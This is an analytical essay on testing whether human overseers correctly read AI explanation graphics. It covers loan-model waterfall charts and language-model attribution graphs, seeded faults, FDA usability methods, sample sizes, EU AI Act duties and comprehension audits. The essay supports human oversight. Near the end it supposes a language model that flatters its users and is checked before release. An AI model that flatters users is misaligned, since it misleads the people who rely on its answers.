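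In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a model that recognised dog breeds, and gave their reasons. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers also told some participants, but not others, about possible misleading signals.

None of the explanations was effective for detecting the fault when people didn't know what to look for. For people who did know, only one method helped, and only when the planted signal was visible. That method measures how much the model relies on a concept the user named in advance.

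In a test with overseers, the tester must not tell them what is wrong, since finding a fault is much harder than confirming one. Each overseer can also discover a particular fault only once. A loan officer who has noticed that the model favours one branch of the bank will check the branch in every later case. The test therefore needs several faults and a separate score for each overseer's first encounter with each one.

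The test should also include different kinds of faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which included an earlier study with 54 people, covered shortcuts like the hospital tag, mislabelled training examples, models in which the researchers had reset some learned numbers, and inputs unlike those in the training data. An officer who is good at spotting shortcuts may still miss that a model's output is unreliable for applicants unlike those in its training data.

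Retraining a small loan model takes little work. Retraining a language model takes more, although the organisers of auditing games have done it. A bank could instead use a real fault confirmed by other means, such as an error discovered after customers complained. Real faults make the test more realistic, but officers may remember them, and the hardest ones to find may still be undiscovered.

### When the graphic hides the fault

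An overseer may miss a fault because the graphic doesn't show it. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmap-style methods worked less well when the planted signal was a blurred background instead of a tag. The methods could also indicate that a model relied on a planted signal when it did not. The tester therefore has to sort the cases before scoring them:

| Model | Graphic | Likely reason for a wrong decision |
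|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Shows the fault | The overseer overlooked or misread it |
| Faulty | Looks normal | The graphic hid the fault |
| Sound | Looks normal | The overseer misread it or was too suspicious |
| Sound | Seems to show a fault | The graphic misled the overseer |

Only the first and third rows measure comprehension. The other two measure fidelity, which the bank also needs to know about but can't improve by training the officers. To tell the two kinds of case apart, the tester can compare the charts that a faulty model and a sound one produce for the same applicant. If the charts look alike, no officer could find the fault from the chart.

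Experts may also disagree about whether something is a fault. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that selects candidates for job interviews. It picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The provider's standard treats this as a sign of unfairness, but the overseer will often have to judge whether it really is unfair. One more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer who dismisses the gap may still have understood the numbers. The tester should write down a rule beforehand, for example that overseers must refer any ratio below 80%, and tell them the rule. Otherwise the test will measure how far they agree with the person who wrote the answer key.

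### Missed faults, false alarms and their costs

Naive readers in a quiz don't decide anything, so one wrong answer is as bad as another. An overseer can make two kinds of mistake, and one is usually worse than the other. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore treat oversight as signal detection, a way of analysing how people tell signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same approach, and lists the ability to notice relevant cues and tell them apart as a precondition for successful monitoring.

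In practice, the tester records how often an overseer flags faulty cases and how often the same person flags sound ones. Here are invented results for two loan officers, with an estimate of how they would do on 1,000 real cases, of which 20 are faulty:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Sound cases flagged | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy on a test with half the cases faulty | 75% | 80% |
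| Faults missed in 1,000 real cases | 2 | 6 |
| Sound cases flagged in 1,000 real cases | 392 | 98 |

Officer B has the higher accuracy. But if a missed fault costs the bank $10,000 and a needless check costs $50, A's mistakes cost $39,600 and B's cost $64,900. If a missed fault costs only $2,000, A's mistakes cost $23,600 and B's cost $16,900, so B is better. To tell which officer did better, the tester needs to know the cost of each kind of mistake and the two rates used to work out the totals, which accuracy alone doesn't give.

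The estimate for real cases assumes that officers behave as they did in the test, but they may not. People who see a fault in half the cases will start to expect one, so they may flag more cases, both faulty and sound, than they would at work.

Some wrong answers are also much worse than others. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, asked 69 people with no background in AI to predict the moves of an AI that played an expanded version of tic-tac-toe. Two groups saw different versions of its explanations. When the researchers scored the 17 predictions as simply right or wrong, the groups differed visibly on only one. They then scored each prediction by how much worse the predicted move was than the AI's actual move, according to the AI's own estimates:

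$$\text{loss} = \left|\,\text{value of the AI's move} - \text{value of the predicted move}\,\right|$$

With this score, the groups differed visibly on six predictions. The groups had only 34 and 35 people, so some of those differences could be due to chance. But the researchers found a plausible cause. One version included a list of the AI's top five options for its previous move. People liked the list, and it helped while the game continued in the same direction. When the game changed suddenly, they kept choosing moves from the old list.

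Loan officers who predict the model's output could get a similar score. If the model gives 0.47, a prediction of 0.45 is nearly right and 0.22 is far off. But the size of an error doesn't always reflect how much it matters. If the bank refuses loans above 0.46, an officer who predicts 0.45 expects an approval when the model's output leads to a refusal.

### How experts reacted to a chart test

Experts may also dislike being tested. In *Testing the Test*, Öney, Abdelaal and colleagues (2024) gave mini-VLAT, the short chart-literacy test, to 13 people with architecture degrees before they tried a new visualisation tool. The test has 12 questions and allows 25 seconds for each.

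Only one of the 13 participants correctly answered the question about a stacked bar chart. On another question, they had to compare unemployment in Washington and Wisconsin on a map. Most understood the map but spent their time looking for the two states. Many seemed stressed, and some lost focus after running out of time on a question. Some doubted that the test was relevant to the tool.

The researchers noticed no difference in how high and low scorers on the test did with the tool, but with 13 participants they could easily have missed one. If someone scored low because they didn't know where Wisconsin is, that score would be a poor reason to send them on a course about charts.

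Öney and colleagues then gave the test to seven researchers in social science, architecture, engineering and computer science, and interviewed them. All seven said 25 seconds was too short. Three still got at least 11 questions right, and some said the pressure kept them focused. One participant with a background in visualisation got seven right and began to doubt their ability. The time limit was based on the average time crowdworkers had taken in an earlier study, and crowdworkers may be faster because they are used to such tests.

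The participants suggested practice questions, and breaks so that a bad answer doesn't affect the next one. Five of the seven preferred questions about their own field. One warned that failing a test about your own field would feel worse, and a social scientist said confirmation bias was possible. An officer who knows the field can answer from expectation without using the chart, so questions about familiar topics need to include some surprising cases.

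The time limit should match how long the experts have for the task at work. A fraud analyst who handles fifty cases in an eight-hour day has just under ten minutes for each, so a ten-minute limit is realistic. That limit would be too short for a safety researcher who may spend days on one attribution graph.

Overseers should also be about as practiced when they take the test as they will be when they use the graphic on the job. Officers who will use a waterfall chart every day should have used it for a while before the test, since their first few attempts would make the chart look worse than it is. Those who will open an attribution graph only when an incident occurs will have forgotten much of their training by then, so they should take the test some months after training.

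### What medical-device makers do

Makers of medical devices have long had to deal with these problems, because a nurse who misreads a pump's display can harm a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes guidance on testing devices with users. It issued the current edition, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, in August 2026.

The 2016 edition of the FDA's human factors guidance recommended at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or differ in ways that would affect how they use it. The recommendation probably still stands. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the FDA lists only three changes in the new edition: updated definitions, a revised section on documentation and the removal of an appendix about reports. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human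 Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the core expectations as unchanged.

Most of the 2016 advice would work for explanation graphics with little alteration:

| Advice for medical devices | Possible use with the loan chart |
|---|---|
| Test each distinct user group | Test loan officers and fraud analysts separately if both use the chart |
| Include every critical task, even rare ones that could cause serious harm | Include a fault that would lead the bank to refuse many good applicants |
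| Define success for each task before the test | Fix the answer key and the rule for referring a case |
| Give participants the training that real users would get, then wait | Use the bank's normal course, and test the officers days later |
| Time a task only if speed matters | Limit the time only if officers have a daily quota |
| Use neutral, open questions to test knowledge that nobody can observe | Ask "What does this bar mean?" instead of "Is this bar in log-odds?" |

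The makers also interview participants about their mistakes, because an error count alone may not show what to change. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three people start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. The interviews show that the options on the screen confused them, and that two others had the same trouble but avoided the error. The makers redesign the screen, and nobody makes the mistake in the next test.

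In another FDA example, people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood test. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it". A loan officer might ignore a chart out of habit too, and a clearer chart wouldn't change the habit.

The FDA also advises makers not to use their own employees as participants, except in rare cases when all the users are necessarily employees. A bank's loan officers and an AI company's safety researchers are in that position. But the bank can leave out anyone who helped to design the chart. Such exclusions are rarely a problem with naive readers, because testers can always find more of them. But suppose an AI company has 20 safety researchers who use attribution graphs. If five helped to design the graph and three others check the answer key, only 12 are left to take the test.

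One part of the medical approach fits explanation graphics less well. In May 2026 the FDA published separate guidance on which test results makers should submit. At a public event about it, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that if a maker of software that detects gut lesions improves the algorithm but doesn't change the screen or how people use it, a short statement is enough. They stressed that this concerns only what makers submit, not how they should test.

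That is reasonable if the user's task stays the same. But a new model can change the task even when the explanation graphic looks identical, because the model may have new faults that nobody has practised finding. A bank that replaces its loan model should at least run a few new seeded cases.

### What 12 or 15 people can show

Suppose all 12 of the available researchers read the attribution graph correctly. If a share $p$ of all such researchers would misread it, the chance that none of $n$ participants does so is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

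$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 12 people, this is 22%. So a perfect result is compatible with more than one researcher in five misreading the graph. With 300 people, the figure is 1%. The same reasoning gives the chance that at least one participant will reveal a misreading:

| People tested | Highest plausible rate if nobody misreads | Chance of revealing a misreading that 20% share | Chance of revealing one that 5% share |
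|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 93% | 46% |
| 15 | 18% | 96% | 54% |
| 59 | 5% | Over 99% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Testing fifteen people is enough to find common misreadings, but the chance of finding one that affects one person in twenty is only slightly better than even.

The FDA justifies its minimum with a more encouraging 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people tried a piece of software. Random groups of 15 drawn from them found an average of 97% of the known problems, and never less than 90%. But the known problems were only those that the 60 people had run into. A problem that affects 1% of users has only a 45% chance of appearing among 60 people, so the study probably missed the rarest problems. The FDA also says that its tests are mainly qualitative. They are meant to find out what goes wrong and why, and 15 people are much better suited to that than to measuring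 how often it happens.

Small tests are better at showing that a graphic fails than that it works. If six of the 12 researchers misread the graph, the true rate of misreading is very unlikely to be below 25%, so the company has good reason to redesign it without testing anyone else.

Giving each person more cases helps less than it seems to. If 12 officers each judge 20 cases, the tester has 240 answers, but an officer who misunderstands the units will get many of their 20 cases wrong for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases per person and $\rho$ is how strongly one person's answers resemble each other. With a modest $\rho$ of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 240 answers give about as much information as 50 independent ones.

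Testing experts has one advantage over testing the public, because if only 12 people will ever use a graph, the company can test all of them. The 22% then no longer applies, because no researchers are left untested. The company still can't be sure how the same 12 people would read a different graph.

### First stage: naive readers

The bank could test its waterfall chart in two stages, starting with 30 naive readers online. They would answer simple questions about finding values and identifying labels, such as where the chart ends, which bars raise the prediction, what the row of combined inputs contains, and what the units are. Burns and colleagues put such questions at the lowest of their six levels.

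Thirty readers have a 96% chance of revealing a misreading that 10% of people share. If each reader takes ten minutes, the test takes five hours in total and none of the loan officers' time. The bank can then fix the chart and try it on 30 new readers.

Some results will apply to loan officers. If people can't tell two colours apart or find the label for a bar, knowing about loans won't help. Missing units will probably confuse both groups too, although officers may learn the units in training.

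A finding that one chart works better than another is less certain to carry over between naive readers and experts. Experts and lay people both predicted a network's responses better from photographs than from synthetic images, and heatmaps helped factory workers and inexperienced online workers by similar amounts. But those tasks depended mostly on looking at pictures. When a task requires knowing what loan data mean, or some readers have years of experience with one kind of chart, the two groups may do better with different charts.

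The share of naive readers who make a mistake doesn't carry over to expert overseers. If 40% of naive readers think a clean payment record would have cut the risk to 0.22, the bank has learned that this mistake is tempting and should include it in the second stage. Loan officers might make it less often because they know the model, or more often because they are used to doing sums with risk scores.

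Good results with one group don't carry over to the other. Some scientists apparently misread error bars because of their training in significance tests, which the naive readers didn't have. And a chart that passes a test with loan officers may still confuse applicants, which matters if the bank wants to show it to them.

### Second stage: loan officers

For the second stage, the bank needs perhaps 40 loan officers who did not help design the chart. It assigns 20 at random to see each applicant's file, the model's score and the chart. The other 20 see only the file and the score.

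The bank then trains four faulty copies of its model. For one of them, it alters the training records to show applicants at branch 12 almost always repaying their loans. To check that this copy has learned the fault, the bank picks past applications from other branches that the copy would refuse, changes only the branch, to 12, and counts how many refusals become approvals. Following Adebayo and colleagues, the bank could require that at least 85% of refusals become approvals in the faulty copy and less than 10% in the sound model. It also checks that the branch has its own bar on the chart and isn't grouped into the row of combined inputs.

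Each officer judges 16 past applications, two from each faulty copy and eight from the sound model. The bank prepares a faulty and a sound version of every application and shows each version to half of the officers in each group, so a case that is difficult for other reasons affects both scores equally. In four of the eight sound cases, the chart should contain something surprising that the bank has checked and found justified, so that officers can't succeed by flagging everything odd.

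For each case, the officer does the following:

1. Accept the model's score or refer the case for investigation.
2. Say in a sentence what, if anything, is wrong.
3. If there was a chart, mark the part of it that led to the decision.

Each officer judges all 16 cases before answering any questions that might give something away, such as what the risk would be without missed payments. Someone then interviews the officer about the mistakes.

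The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | With the chart | Without the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases referred | 60% | 35% |
| Sound cases referred | 20% | 15% |

If 20 of every 1,000 real cases are faulty, the chart would help officers catch five more faults but also lead them to make 49 more needless checks. At $50 a check, that is $490 for each extra fault caught, which should be worth paying if a missed fault costs the bank thousands of dollars.

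The estimate is rough, however. If officers' rates for faulty cases have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point gain runs from about 9 to 41 points. The test could easily have missed a real gain of ten points. The five-point rise in false alarms could also be due to chance.

The bank still has to check why officers referred the faulty cases. If an officer refers a branch 12 application because the debt looks high, the decision counts as a success but the officer hasn't understood the fault. If officers with the chart mention the actual fault in only 30% of faulty cases, half of their successes would have come from luck or general suspicion, and the bank should use the interviews to find out what they thought the chart meant.

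If the bank changes the chart afterwards, it will need to test the new version with different faults, because by then the officers will have told each other about branch 12.

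## Whether testing with overseers should be required

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring a test like the bank's, but no provision plainly requires one. The Act's strictest rules for AI in use apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for credit scoring. The Act calls the developer of such a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer", so a bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both.

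### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires a provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be "comprehensible to deployers". The Commission's *Article 14* also requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables overseers "to correctly interpret" its output, though only "as appropriate and proportionate".

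If all of a bank's loan officers mistook log-odds for probabilities, the bank could hardly claim that they were able to interpret the output correctly. But neither article specifies how to check whether they can. A provider could label the axis, write a manual and argue that it has enabled people to read the chart, even if they still misread it.

The best argument for a duty to test comes from the European Commission's *Article 9*. Providers must test a high-risk system before they put it on the market, to ensure that it is "in compliance with the requirements set out in this Section", which includes Articles 13 and 14. They must set metrics and thresholds in advance, and when they reduce risks they must consider what knowledge, experience and training to expect of the deployer. Together, these provisions could oblige the bank to set a threshold (say, that 90% of loan officers can name the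 chart's units) and test whether they meet it.

That reading is plausible, but a provider could dispute it. Article 9 covers testing systems, and its wording fits measuring a model's error rate better than measuring a person's understanding. A provider might also "test" for compliance with Article 14 by confirming that a manual and a training course exist. The law seems to require some evidence that overseers can interpret the output, but it lets the provider choose what kind.

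The bank has time to decide, because an amending law has postponed these duties. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The duties generally don't cover a safety researcher who studies a language model before its release, so her employer can't rely on Articles 13 and 14 for rules about attribution graphs.

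### Draft guidance on oversight

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans further guidelines on how to comply. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the AI Act.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published more practical advice, also non-binding. It suggests dealing with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output, through a "forced error mode" that tests how far users trust the system. To help people interpret output, it suggests only design measures, such as adapting the language to the reader and using counterfactuals. Leaving counterfactuals untested is risky, since seven of the nine people in the Explanation Navigator interviews misread one.

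A draft European standard on human oversight has a similar gap. The table of contents of the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), lists a clause on testing for automation bias. The headings on interpreting outputs cover support and training material for overseers but don't mention a test. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft in August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also in preparation.

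A test for automation bias can't replace a comprehension test, because an officer may use the applicant's payslips to catch a wrong prediction without looking at the chart.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments with overseers. A checklist might include whether the overseer has had adequate training. A bank could tick that item after a one-hour course that nobody understood. Experiments provide real evidence but need specialists, and their results may not apply to other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest, as one compromise, starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the results are unclear. For explanation graphics this could miss a lot, because the checklist results may be clear even if everybody misreads the chart.

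### Auditing what researchers understand

AI companies face a related problem with their own staff. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that approving such work without understanding it is meaningless. Their proposal, from October 2026, works as follows:

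1. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains a model, and study it without telling the people responsible.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. For perhaps 90 minutes, the staff explain what they did, why, and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.
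4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the work until the staff have put the problem right.

Random audits could detect a widespread problem with modest effort. If staff would fail a quarter of all audits, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they would fail only 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. No AI company has tried the scheme yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature.

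An audit of this kind could pass a team that relies on a badly designed graphic, because the team passes if, for each important question, at least one member can answer it. If only one loan officer in ten understands a chart, the chart is bad, because the other nine work from it too. The remedies also differ, since staff who fail an audit go back and study their work, whereas a graphic that fails a comprehension test may need a new design.

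The audits also don't require anyone to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour, since the whole industry has a limited understanding of these. Attribution graphs are meant to show these internals and causes. But the audits do cover how staff analysed their results, so if a team based a conclusion on an attribution graph, an auditor could ask what the graph supports and what it leaves out.

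### Outside evaluators as new readers

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither pledge includes testing what people understand.

These evaluators would be a new group of intended users, because researchers had made the graphics for their immediate colleagues. The evaluators would probably know the field but not the company's habits, such as which nodes the team has learned to ignore. The company could test each evaluator on a few graphs with known answers on arrival and a few more some weeks later. Errors that disappeared by the second test would suggest what the graph should state for newcomers. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to rotate, which would regularly bring in new readers.

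The company shouldn't hold the scores, though, because it could use a low mark on a graph-reading test as an excuse to dismiss an evaluator whose conclusions it disliked.

### Training instead of testing

A bank may prefer to train its officers rather than test its chart, but it can't tell whether they have learned anything unless it tests them. Training can work, as it did for people who practised with the Explanation Navigator chatbot, and the researchers know this because they gave everyone a quiz. AESIA recommends that training for high-risk systems come with an evaluation.

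Experience is even less of a guarantee. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. The study concerned over-reliance rather than misread graphics, and the EDPS still recommends training, but the finding is a reason to check that the training worked.

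Article 9 also lists better design before information and training. That order makes sense for a chart with a confusing axis, because the bank can relabel the axis once but would have to teach every new recruit to convert log-odds. But no label will make an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes readable to a beginner, so the company should train people first and then test the graph and the training together.

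### Tools that change too fast

A formal study of an attribution graph could easily be out of date before it is finished. Hanna and colleagues released their graph software in 2025, and by 2026 other researchers had proposed new ways to label and calculate the graphs. If every change required validation like that for medical devices, researchers might stop improving their graphics.

But many misreadings will still be possible after a redesign. Readers can mistake a direct effect for a total one in any graph whose arrows show direct effects, and can overlook what the software removed from any pruned graph. A company could therefore reuse its test questions. If 12 researchers each spent half an hour on a new version, the test would take six hours of their time. By comparison, labelling a single graph by hand can take one to two hours, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate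 Attribution Graphs*. Writing the questions and checking the answers against the model would take longer, but the company could also reuse much of that work.

Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat such tests. It would make sense to repeat them when the meaning of a mark changes, such as when the arrows are calculated in a new way, but not when only the font changes.

### Fidelity before comprehension

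A graphic that people fully understand can still mislead them if it is wrong about the model, and attribution graphs can be badly wrong. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines graphs built with sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activity as a small number of active features. In the main example, the autoencoder scores 32,768 features at each position in the text and keeps the top 16. The usual graph is built on the assumption that the same 16 will be kept after a researcher switches off a feature in the previous layer. Across five pairs of autoencoders, the selected features changed in 74% to 89% of cases.

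When the usual graph was used to predict how the next layer's features would respond, the median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. Li proposed a graph that makes the selection again, which cut the error to 0.121. These figures come from a very small language model, so they may not hold for the models that companies release.

Better comprehension is worth much less when the graphic is often false. Suppose that people who can't read a chart ignore it, and people who can read it believe it. Out of 100 readings, the results would be:

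| Charts that are faithful | Readers who understand | Correctly informed | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 90% | 45 | 45 |
| 90% | 60% | 54 | 6 |
| 90% | 90% | 81 | 9 |

With charts that are right only half the time, clearer design misleads as many extra people as it informs. A company should therefore check fidelity first and not spend its overseers' time on a graphic that fails. (The table is unfair to comprehension in one respect, since many people who misread a chart don't ignore it but act on their mistake.)

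Even so, overseers can't tell from a fidelity score how to use the graph. When Li used both graphs to predict how the model's choice of verb form would change, the corrected graph did worse than the usual one. Overseers should therefore use the corrected graph to find out which features will respond, but they may do better with the usual one when predicting the output. Even if a company published all these error rates, its overseers could still choose the wrong graph, and only a comprehension test would reveal that.

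### Letting AI systems read the graphs

People may soon rarely read attribution graphs themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that staff increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". If an AI reads the graphs, testing whether humans can read them may seem pointless.

Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to automate one of the slowest steps, in which researchers sort a graph's features into labelled groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. They tested it on 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. GPT-5 mini found a group for the middle step, such as "Texas", in 97 cases. In two others it overlooked relevant features, and in the last the graph contained none. Suppressing the groups it had found made the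 right answer less likely, so the labels referred to something the model used.

However, the researchers knew they were looking for Texas, whereas an overseer who suspects a hidden fault doesn't know what to look for. Patel and colleagues came closer to that situation by labelling 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and having another AI model pick the most interesting. People reviewed only ten and found two worth presenting. In one, the model was completing "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features about rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model seemed to be planning to name a river. That find is useful, but it doesn't show how many of the 990 graphs that people never reviewed were worth seeing.

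Patel and colleagues also found the labels too coarse on arithmetic prompts, and they tested only one small language model. On 15 graphs that people had labelled, the automatic groups did as well as the human ones or slightly better, but AI models did the scoring. Nobody tested whether an overseer would draw the right conclusion from the groups.

Automatic reading changes the comprehension test but largely doesn't remove the need for one. The overseer would see ten graphs with AI-written labels, so the test should use those labels and include some deliberate mistakes. It should also cover what the overseer concludes from the selection, because a tired reader could easily confuse "the AI found nothing worrying" with the much stronger claim that "there is nothing worrying". If no person reads anything, there is no human oversight to test, which would conflict with Article 14 for a high-risk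 system.

### Graphics for exploration

A researcher who makes an attribution graph to get ideas for her next experiment is both its designer and its reader. Patel and colleagues treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses. If the researcher misreads a graph, she switches off the feature she suspects, sees no effect and has lost an afternoon. A compulsory test would take more time than most of the mistakes it prevented would waste, and it would discourage her from trying new kinds of picture.

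The best argument for requiring tests of graphics used for exploration is that a researcher may not run the experiment that would check her finding. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues watched had charts to explore and still missed most of the less obvious faults. A wrong label can also spread if colleagues reuse it without checking. But requiring researchers to confirm a finding by experiment before passing it on would deal with both problems more directly than testing the graphic would, so a testing requirement is poorly suited to exploration.

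### Graphics behind a release or a shutdown

The case for requiring tests is stronger when someone other than the designer has to act on the graphic. Suppose a safety officer is given an attribution graph as the main evidence that a model no longer flatters its users. She didn't make the graph and may be unable to rerun the analysis behind it. If she misreads it and approves the release, the public bears much of the harm, so the company has too little reason to pay for a test. Voluntary testing is also unreliable because designers often misjudge what readers will see, and a designer who wrongly thinks a graph is clear will see no need to test it.

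However, no study described here shows that organisations make better release decisions after testing their graphics. The groups of experts available for testing are often so small that the true error rate could be substantial even after a perfect score, yet a company might advertise that score as proof of safety. Langer and colleagues also worry that small businesses may lack the staff to work out what would count as compliance. These are good reasons not to set a legal pass mark yet, but weaker reasons not to require a company to run a small test and report the results, including any misreadings.

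A law that requires tests only for explanation graphics could also backfire, because a bank could avoid the tests by removing the graphics and showing its officers only a score. To prevent this, the requirement should cover decisions made with the model, whether or not officers see a graphic. The bank would have to show that its officers can use the material they have at work to answer certain questions about the model, such as whether a prediction relied on the applicant's branch, and officers with only a score would fail.

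Overseers have less time to decide whether to shut a system down than whether to release it, so a test of graphics used for shutdown decisions should give them less time too. But if stopping the system for an hour would do little harm, the overseer should stop it first and study the graphic afterwards. Reading the graphic correctly then matters for deciding whether to switch the system back on.
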